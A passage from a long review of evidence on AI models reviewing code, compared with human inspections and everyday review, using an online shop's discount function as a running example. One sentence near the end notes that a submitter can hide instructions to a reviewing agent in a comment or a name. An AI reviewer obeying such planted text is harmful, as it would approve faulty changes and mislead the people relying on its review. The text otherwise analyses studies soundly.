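| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.0, then 8.7 | 1.9, then 3.1 | 61.2, then 27.2 | 5.3, then 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3, then 27.4 | 4.9, then 6.1 | 90.8, then 23.6 | 1.5, then 1.7 |
| Mistral Small | 50.0, then 16.5 | 3.7, then 5.5 | 74.1, then 43.5 | 4.3, then 4.7 |

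Missed faults rose slightly for four of the models because some faulty programs pass the available tests. The filter only turns rejections into acceptances, so it can't explain the small drop for Gemini, which may be due to differences between runs.

Unlike the longer prompts, the filter made the combined verdict better at distinguishing faulty code from correct code. Claude's d' rose from about 2.2 to 3.2 on HumanEval and from 1.3 to 2.2 on MBPP. At the HumanEval rates, in a batch of 1,000 changes with 100 faulty ones, the share of rejected changes that are actually faulty would rise from 19% to 55%.

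However, these results rely on the benchmark's own reference tests, which a real project may lack, especially for a new feature. Since a correct benchmark program should pass those tests, a team that had them could clear many false alarms by running them, without a reviewer or a proposed fix. Jin and Chen don't compare their filter with that simpler method. A team without reference tests would depend on tests written by a model, which can also reject correct programs.

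The filter could also discard a correct finding. Suppose the reviewer reports that the threshold in the shop's function is wrong and proposes changing `>` to `>=`. If the suite contains only orders of 50 and 200, both versions give the same answers and pass, so the filter accepts the faulty code. A test with an order of 100 prevents this, because the original fails it and the fix passes.

The finding about the missing log is harder to protect from the filter. If the reviewer only adds the log, both versions return the same amount for every order, so the filter would overturn a correct rejection however many orders it tried, unless a test inspected the log. A team using such a filter should therefore apply it only to findings about behaviour that its tests check.

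### Requiring a failing test

A reviewer that can run code can support a finding with a failing test. Guo and colleagues tested how much such evidence helps. They collected 154 patches GPT-5.4 had produced for SWE-bench issues, and 101 of them failed the official tests. Omissions accounted for 76 of the 101. Six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, then judged the patches with different kinds of evidence. The comparison does not measure the effect of adversarial wording.

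Reviewers that read only the patch were poor at catching omissions. In an initial set of nine patches with omissions, Llama accepted all of them and GPT-4.1 caught 27% on average over repeated runs. Organised notes about possible gaps made the reviewers more likely to reject patches, but nobody had checked whether the notes were right. With these notes, GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the defective patches and 62% of the acceptable ones in a later set of 122.

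GPT-4.1 judged all 122 patches correctly when it also saw the results of the official tests. This is almost circular, since the same tests determined which patches counted as defective. Even with those results, Qwen 2.5 72B rejected 47% of the acceptable patches. Some of the smaller models' errors came with an explanation that the tests had failed, although the results they were given showed that the tests had passed. Guo and colleagues recommend letting a script act on a clear test result instead of asking a small model to interpret it.

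They then built a version that doesn't need the official tests. It works in four steps:

1. The system rejects a submission that changes no code.
2. It rejects a patch that introduces an error that static analysis can detect without running the program.
3. A model writes a test from the issue and the patch. The system keeps the test only if the old code fails it because the requested behaviour is missing. It then runs the test on the patched code, rejecting the patch if the test still fails and accepting it if the test passes.
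4. If no usable test exists, Llama 3.1 8B reviews the patch and may answer that it is uncertain.

The third step screens out tests that don't check the new rule. For the shop, a test with an order of 50 would pass both before and after the discount was added, so it wouldn't check the discount. A test with an order of 200 would fail on the old code and pass on the faulty new function. This would meet the system's condition, so the system would accept the function despite its three faults.

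On 121 later patches, rejecting a patch because it failed a test was right 82% of the time, while accepting one because it passed was right only 30% of the time. This supports treating one passing test as weak evidence. The case for relying on failing tests is weaker than the 82% suggests, because 89 of the 121 patches were defective and rejecting patches at random would have been right 74% of the time. Only two of the system's 21 false alarms came before the final review, which implies that the 82% is based on about 11 rejections.

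The tests and automatic rules together settled only 36 cases. Llama reviewed the other 85 and caused the remaining 19 false alarms. Overall, the system rejected 76% of defective patches but also 66% of acceptable ones. A stronger final reviewer might have done better, but we can't tell from this experiment how much better.

### From requirements to tests

Deciding what to test is often the hard part. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026), an agent first writes a list of behavioural rules in partly formal language, then writes tests from it. In 61.1% of runs, the list included the rule that a known bug violated. When it did, the tests exposed the bug 54.9% of the time, compared with 19.4% when the rule was missing. Together, these rates mean that about 41% of runs found the bug.

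Some bugs may be easier both to describe and to test, so the difference doesn't prove that writing the rule caused the improvement. Having the right rule also wasn't enough. In 36 runs, the agent ignored a stated rule or left a branch of the code untested. In another 20, its test ran the faulty code but checked the result too loosely.

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) similarly turns documentation into a checklist of features and then into tests. It adds any public tests for the program, because they often cover edge cases that the documentation omits. For the shop, the checklist would have separate entries for the discount, the gift cards and the log, which would make it easier to notice if no test inspects the log.

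Some systems let tests overrule the reviewer. In *ExecuGraph* (2026), a workflow for generating server code, one agent reads the program and comments on its logic but can't block it, and test results decide instead. The developers chose this design partly because an early version had suppressed correct code when its reviewer was confidently wrong. If the system has no tests, it checks only that the program runs and marks the result as poorly tested.

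This protects working code from false alarms, but it would let the shop's missing log through unless a test covered it. A safer rule would let a reviewer block a change with either of two kinds of claim. If the reviewer claimed that the code returns the wrong result, it would have to supply an input, the expected result and the requirement that justifies that result. If it claimed that something is missing, it would have to quote the requirement and show where it looked. Nobody has tested this exact rule, and someone would still need to confirm the second kind of claim.

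### What a formal proof would require

A test checks one order, while a formal proof could cover every possible order. The shop would first need to state its rule mathematically:

- If goods + gift cards < 100, the amount due is goods + gift cards.
- Otherwise, the amount due is 0.9 × goods + gift cards.

It would then need a precise account of how the programming language behaves and a computer-checkable proof that the function follows the rule for every permitted input. The reviewer wouldn't have to trust the writer. Guo and colleagues trace this idea to *proof-carrying code*, a 1990s method in which untrusted code comes with a certificate that the recipient's computer can check.

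Writing the rule as a formula requires deciding whether gift cards count towards the threshold, which the original specification left open. This formula counts them. If the shop meant to exclude them, a valid proof would only confirm that the code follows the wrong rule. The formula also leaves out the log, which would need its own statement and proof.

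## How does review by a model compare with review by people?

A proof can confirm that the online shop's function follows a formula, but only someone who knows the shop can say whether gift cards should count towards the discount. That is one reason to keep people in the review. In one study, inspectors caught 82% of a program's errors. In another, only a quarter of what reviewers found affected the program's visible behaviour. The second figure doesn't measure how many of the program's faults the reviewers caught, so it doesn't conflict with the first.

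### What a formal inspection catches

The 82% comes from a COBOL program of 4,439 statements that two programmers at the insurer Aetna wrote in 1975. According to Fagan, between three and five people inspected its design and later its code, and found 38 errors per thousand statements. Further checks before the acceptance test turned up 8 more. The acceptance test and six months of use turned up none. Fagan calculates the rate like this:

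detection efficiency = errors found by inspection / errors present before inspection × 100

Nobody knows how many errors were present, so the rate is a share of the errors that people eventually found. Any error that went unnoticed for six months would make the true rate lower. In a systems programming project, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. Both figures combine design and code inspections, so neither is a detection rate for code review alone.

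These inspections took a lot of work. For systems code, Fagan allowed an hour of preparation for every 125 lines and an hour of meeting for every 150. At that pace, four people would spend a total of about 59 working hours on 1,000 lines, not counting repairs. A trained moderator, preferably from another project, ran the meeting and stopped it after two hours because people found fewer errors after that. If the repairs changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

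The inspectors also had checklists and a ranking of the errors found in recent inspections. Fagan thought this essential, since people "have to be taught or prompted to find errors effectively". The same seems to be true of models, which explained faults when asked about particular conditions but rarely mentioned them in an open review.

Fagan compared inspections with walk-throughs, which are looser meetings led by the person who wrote the design or code. In later testing, a sample of inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than a sample reviewed in a walk-through. He considered the comparison difficult because walk-throughs varied so much from place to place, but it's still a reason not to treat every kind of human review as the same standard.

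### Reading code against its specification

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, ran an experiment on people doing almost exactly the job of a reading-only reviewer. Thirty-two professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation each examined three small programs, with a different technique for each:

- In code reading, they worked out what each part of the program did, combined the parts into a description of the whole, and compared that with the specification. They couldn't run anything.
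- In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification, ran the program and checked its output.
- In structural testing, they chose inputs that would run every statement, and saw the specification only after they had finished running the program.

The code readers did best, finding 16.0 percentage points more of a program's faults than the testers did on average (95% interval 9.9 to 22.1) and about 1.5 more faults per hour. They did so even though most of these programmers were used to functional testing and the code had no comments. Among 42 students, however, readers did no better than functional testers.

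Readers and functional testers both found more omissions than structural testers, 44% of whom found none. Inputs chosen to run every existing line won't necessarily expose a missing one. Among the professionals, those who read code also judged their own performance most accurately. Their estimates of the share of faults they had found had a correlation of 0.79 with the real share, while the functional testers' estimates had no relation to it. Accurate estimates let reviewers recognize when a review has gone badly and ask for a second one.

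So reading code without running it is not inherently weak, at least for trained people who systematically compare the code with its specification. But individuals differed widely, the programs were small, and the testers made up their inputs in one session instead of using an established suite. Basili and Selby list no false-alarm rate among their measures, so a d' can't be calculated for their readers and compared with a model's.

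### What people find in everyday reviews

Few teams now hold inspections like Fagan's. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird studied Microsoft's use of the lighter kind of review that has replaced them. An author sends the changed files to colleagues, who comment on particular lines in a review tool, often at different times. Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 developers do this, sorted 570 comments and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing, but only a small proportion of comments were about defects, and most of those concerned minor, low-level logic. Reviewers spent much of their effort understanding the change. They also spread knowledge through the team and suggested other solutions.

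Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 759 defects from nine industrial reviews and 23 student ones. They counted anything the review team agreed was a departure from quality, so an unhelpful name and a wrong calculation each counted as a defect. They separated functional defects, which affect what a program does, from problems that make it harder to understand or change. They cite Siy and Votta's earlier study of 130 inspection sessions, which also recorded false alarms. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* applies a similar division to more than 1,400 changes made during review in two projects.

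| Source | What people reviewed | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagan | Design and code of an insurance program | 82% found | Errors known after six months of use |
| Fagan | Design and code of a systems program | About two thirds found | Errors reported during development |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius | Industrial and student code | 25% functional | Defects found in review |
| Siy and Votta | Code in 130 inspection sessions | 18% functional, 22% false alarms | All findings |
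| *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* | Changes to two open-source projects | About 25% functional | Problems fixed in review |

Only Fagan's two rows give any information about recall. The share of findings that are functional doesn't show how many of the real faults a reviewer found. Suppose a reviewer of the shop's function reports one of its three real faults, that the discount should start at exactly 100, and also asks for a clearer name, a comment and a shorter last line. A quarter of these findings are functional, as in the table, but the share would be the same for a reviewer who found all three faults and made nine remarks about style.

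In Siy and Votta's sessions, people also raised false alarms, reporting more faults that weren't real than faults that would make the program fail. A team that wanted only functional faults would have had to set aside 82 of every 100 findings, though 60 of those were useful for other purposes. In the open-source projects, developers discarded between 7% and 35% of review comments. Zhong and colleagues' figure for agents is much higher, but it isn't comparable because it counts suggested code, not comments.

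Beating a colleague's quick look at a pull request therefore doesn't show that a model can match Fagan's process, in which four prepared people work from the design documents. Likewise, a model that falls short of that process may still beat the quick look. Most teams would never pay for Fagan's process, so the quick look is usually what a model would replace.

### People reviewing agents' code

Human reviewers are not very consistent, so one person's decision can't be relied on as the correct answer. In METR's study of AI-written patches, maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had already merged. That rate is similar to the 26.2% of correct HumanEval programs that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected under the shortest prompt, although the maintainers were judging style and fit as well as correctness.

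The maintainers did find problems in AI-written patches that had passed the tests, but how many faults they overlooked is unknown.

*The End of Code Review*, a position paper by Martin Monperrus, predicts that people will review agents' code badly. An agent can write hundreds of plausible lines that contain a subtle mistake. When the tests pass and careful reading would take too long, the reviewer approves the change without really checking it. Agents also write code faster than people can read it, so the queue grows and each review gets less time. The argument about the queue is strong. For the claim that reviewers stop checking, Monperrus cites a 2015 paper on Microsoft's reviews, published well before coding agents existed. METR's maintainers rejected many changes, but people taking part in a study may read more carefully than reviewers with a long queue of pull requests.

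Most respondents to the LeadDev survey said developers still review AI-generated code manually, but their answers don't show how much of it those developers read.

### When a model and people judge the same rules

*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's judgements directly with those of people. The benchmark gives coding agents 20 projects, mostly in C++, such as a bookstore system and a Scheme interpreter. Tests score what each program does, then scripts and a model check rules that tests can't easily cover. To validate the model, several human annotators judged the same submissions by the same criteria, and their majority verdict determined whether each had broken a requirement. The model agreed with the majority in 85.2% of cases, and Cohen's kappa was 0.710.

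Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by luck. Imagine that people find that 90 of 100 programs follow a rule, and that a model approves all 100 without reading them. It agrees with the people 90% of the time and has learned nothing. The formula takes that into account:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each side says yes. In the imagined case it is also 90%, so kappa is 0. Complete agreement gives 1. From the two figures that Lu and colleagues report, chance agreement must have been about 49%:

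κ = (0.852 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.71

The model therefore got about 71% of the way from lucky agreement to complete agreement. It was certainly not approving everything blindly.

The model and the majority differed in about one case in seven, and neither number shows which was right. Suppose two of three annotators assume that the shop logs its discounts in another file, while the model searches the repository and correctly reports that no such log exists. This would count as an error by the model. If the model and all three annotators made the same wrong assumption, it would count as a success. A model that invents violations can also have the same kappa as one that overlooks them, because kappa treats both kinds of disagreement alike. To find out who was right, someone would have to check the code against the requirement in each disputed case, and preferably in a sample of the undisputed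 ones.

Lu and colleagues' account of the comparison also omits how well the annotators agreed with one another. If two annotators typically had a kappa of about 0.7, the model would be about as consistent with the group as any member of it, but if they typically had 0.95, it would be much less consistent. The account doesn't give the number of annotators or submissions either, so readers can't tell how precise the 0.710 is.

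The rules were narrow. In the benchmark's list, scripts handle most explicit requirements, such as a ban on certain libraries or on editing a template. Apart from general readability, the model judges only five rules, in three of the 20 projects. One forbids the bookstore program to keep its main data permanently in memory, and another forbids direct writes to a matrix in a graphics-processor exercise. These rules limit how the program is built, while the tests check whether it returns the right answer. So the agreement supports using a model to check explicit construction rules, but it is little evidence of whether the model could spot the shop's wrong threshold. Nothing in the account of the test suggests that the model was given an adversarial instruction, so this is evidence about model review in general.

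### Critics, contractors and teams of both

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people at finding faults in code. OpenAI trained a model to criticise code written by ChatGPT, using examples in which people had inserted subtle faults and described each one as if they had just caught it in review. On code with naturally occurring faults, evaluators preferred the model's criticism to a person's in 63% of cases. The models also caught more faults than contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code.

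The contractors did not maintain the code they read, and a preference for one written criticism over another is weaker evidence than a confirmed fault. The critics were also specially trained, so their lead can't be attributed to a prompt.

The result for teams has held up better. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many faults as the critic did alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones. This suggests that a person improves the precision of a model's review more than its recall. Comfy now uses Claude Opus for similar filtering, so it is unclear whether that filtering still needs a person. The critics of 2024 have long been superseded, and OpenAI has trained a newer reviewer for Codex, which Trębacz and colleagues describe. The acceptance rates they report measure how developers respond to its comments, but not what the same developers would have found without them.

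A trial could measure how a model's findings affect human review by giving similar agent-written changes to people with the findings and to people without them. Both sets would include changes with confirmed faults and some entirely correct changes. The most informative faults would be those the model had missed. If people with a list of findings check the list and stop reading, they will catch fewer of these than people who start without one. A team could then catch more of the faults the model reports but fewer of the rest, and the loss might not show in the total number of faults found. Having people write down their own findings before they open the model's would be a simple precaution, though it would take up some of the time the model was meant to save.

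### The case for replacing human review

Monperrus wants agents to approve routine changes, and people to step in only when an agent is uncertain or the risk exceeds a set limit. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for comments. He argues that agents already serve every purpose of review more cheaply than people do. This includes spreading knowledge, because agents can write an explanation of each change as it merges. He presents no new experiment, so his argument depends on the studies he cites.

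Much of that evidence is about writing code, such as the rise in SWE-bench scores from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. Those scores count patches that pass the benchmark's tests, and when Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests, nearly a fifth of the passing patches failed. Being good at fixing issues also doesn't show that an agent is good at judging fixes. On review itself, he cites a 2022 model whose comments were comparable to human ones on part of a test set. He also cites a 2023 evaluation in which models detected the same categories of defect as people, though they could do that and still find far fewer defects in each category.

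He also describes agents' reviews as instantaneous and deterministic. Anthropic's reviews take 20 minutes on average, which is still much less than a day. Agents' reviews aren't always deterministic, either. In Dong's experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra kept producing new objections when it reviewed the same programs again.

Monperrus argues on economic grounds that human review adds less and less as agents improve. Whether it still adds enough depends on which faults the agent misses. Suppose there are 100 faults, and an agent catches 80 while a person working alone would catch 50. If their misses are unrelated, the person will find 10 of the remaining 20. If the remaining faults are also the hardest for people, the person may find two, and if they are faults that only an insider would recognise, perhaps 18. Monperrus says that human review no longer adds enough, but doesn't measure the faults that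 agents miss. In Kumar's benchmark, the best model raised only 31% of the human reviewers' points, which suggests that people still notice a good deal that models don't. Many of those points were probably about maintainability, though, and a team may be willing to miss some of these.

Monperrus proposes that several agents must all approve a change before it goes through, so that one can catch what another misses. This makes missed faults less likely, though models make some of the same mistakes. It also blocks more correct changes. If three reviewers each independently reject 10% of correct changes, together they will block about 27%. Under his plan, a person would often have to deal with those changes. He recommends specialised models for security problems that both the writing and reviewing agents tend to miss, but a security model is no better than a general one at working out what the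 shop means by "100 or more".

Someone who submits a change can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or a name, and no defence fully solves this. Comments can mislead human reviewers too, but people won't obey one that tells them to approve the code.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Danjou, a developer, takes the opposite view in *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, although he has handed over nearly as much to agents as Monperrus would like. He hasn't read a full diff line by line in weeks. Instead, several agents attack each pull request, each prompted to break it in a different way. He doesn't trust any of them individually, because they share a base model and raise false alarms, but he reasons that a reviewer only has to point to one thing worth checking, while the writer has to get everything right. He relies for assurance on automated checks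 that he has read himself and on a last look at the change.

In that last look, he checks whether the change fits what people at the company know but never documented, such as an agreement in a chat to leave a module alone before a release. He admits he can't cleanly prove that the agents catch more than he would alone.

Despite his paper's title, Monperrus would keep human oversight for changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. The two positions then differ mainly over who notices that a change depends on such a requirement. Suppose the shop's owner once promised a wholesale customer a discount from 80 upwards and never wrote it down. Agents compare the code with the specification, find that they match and approve the change. Nothing they can see gives them a reason to report uncertainty. If people reviewed only the changes that agents were unsure about, they would miss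 this one, even though it is the kind Monperrus wants them to oversee.

Human review isn't a guarantee here either. The owner would spot the problem, but a developer who joined last month would not. This is a reason to ask the right person about certain changes, such as anything that affects prices, but little reason to require a colleague's approval, whoever the colleague is, on every pull request. It is also a reason to write things down, since an agent can check each promise the owner records as a requirement. Danjou reports, from experience and not measurement, that models make better-informed decisions once they can read a company's tickets, notes and incident history. His report fits the association between explicit specifications and success on hidden tests.

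### Who answers for the change

Legal and company rules often call for a named person to have made a decision, and Monperrus accepts that automated approval leaves a gap in accountability when a change causes harm. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code where someone must bear legal responsibility. He argues that privacy and fairness should be addressed in the requirements and in monitoring after release, not in a compulsory review of each pull request.

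Being responsible for a change is different from detecting its faults. A manager who approves the shop's function without reading it is answerable for the result, but customers with orders of exactly 100 still pay too much. An agent could catch that fault without being answerable to anyone. A team that needs both could have the reviewer give the approver a short list of the requirements, each with either a test input and the amount charged or the line of code that writes the log. The shop's owner could see in a minute that an order of 100 costs 100, and could refuse the change without reading Python.
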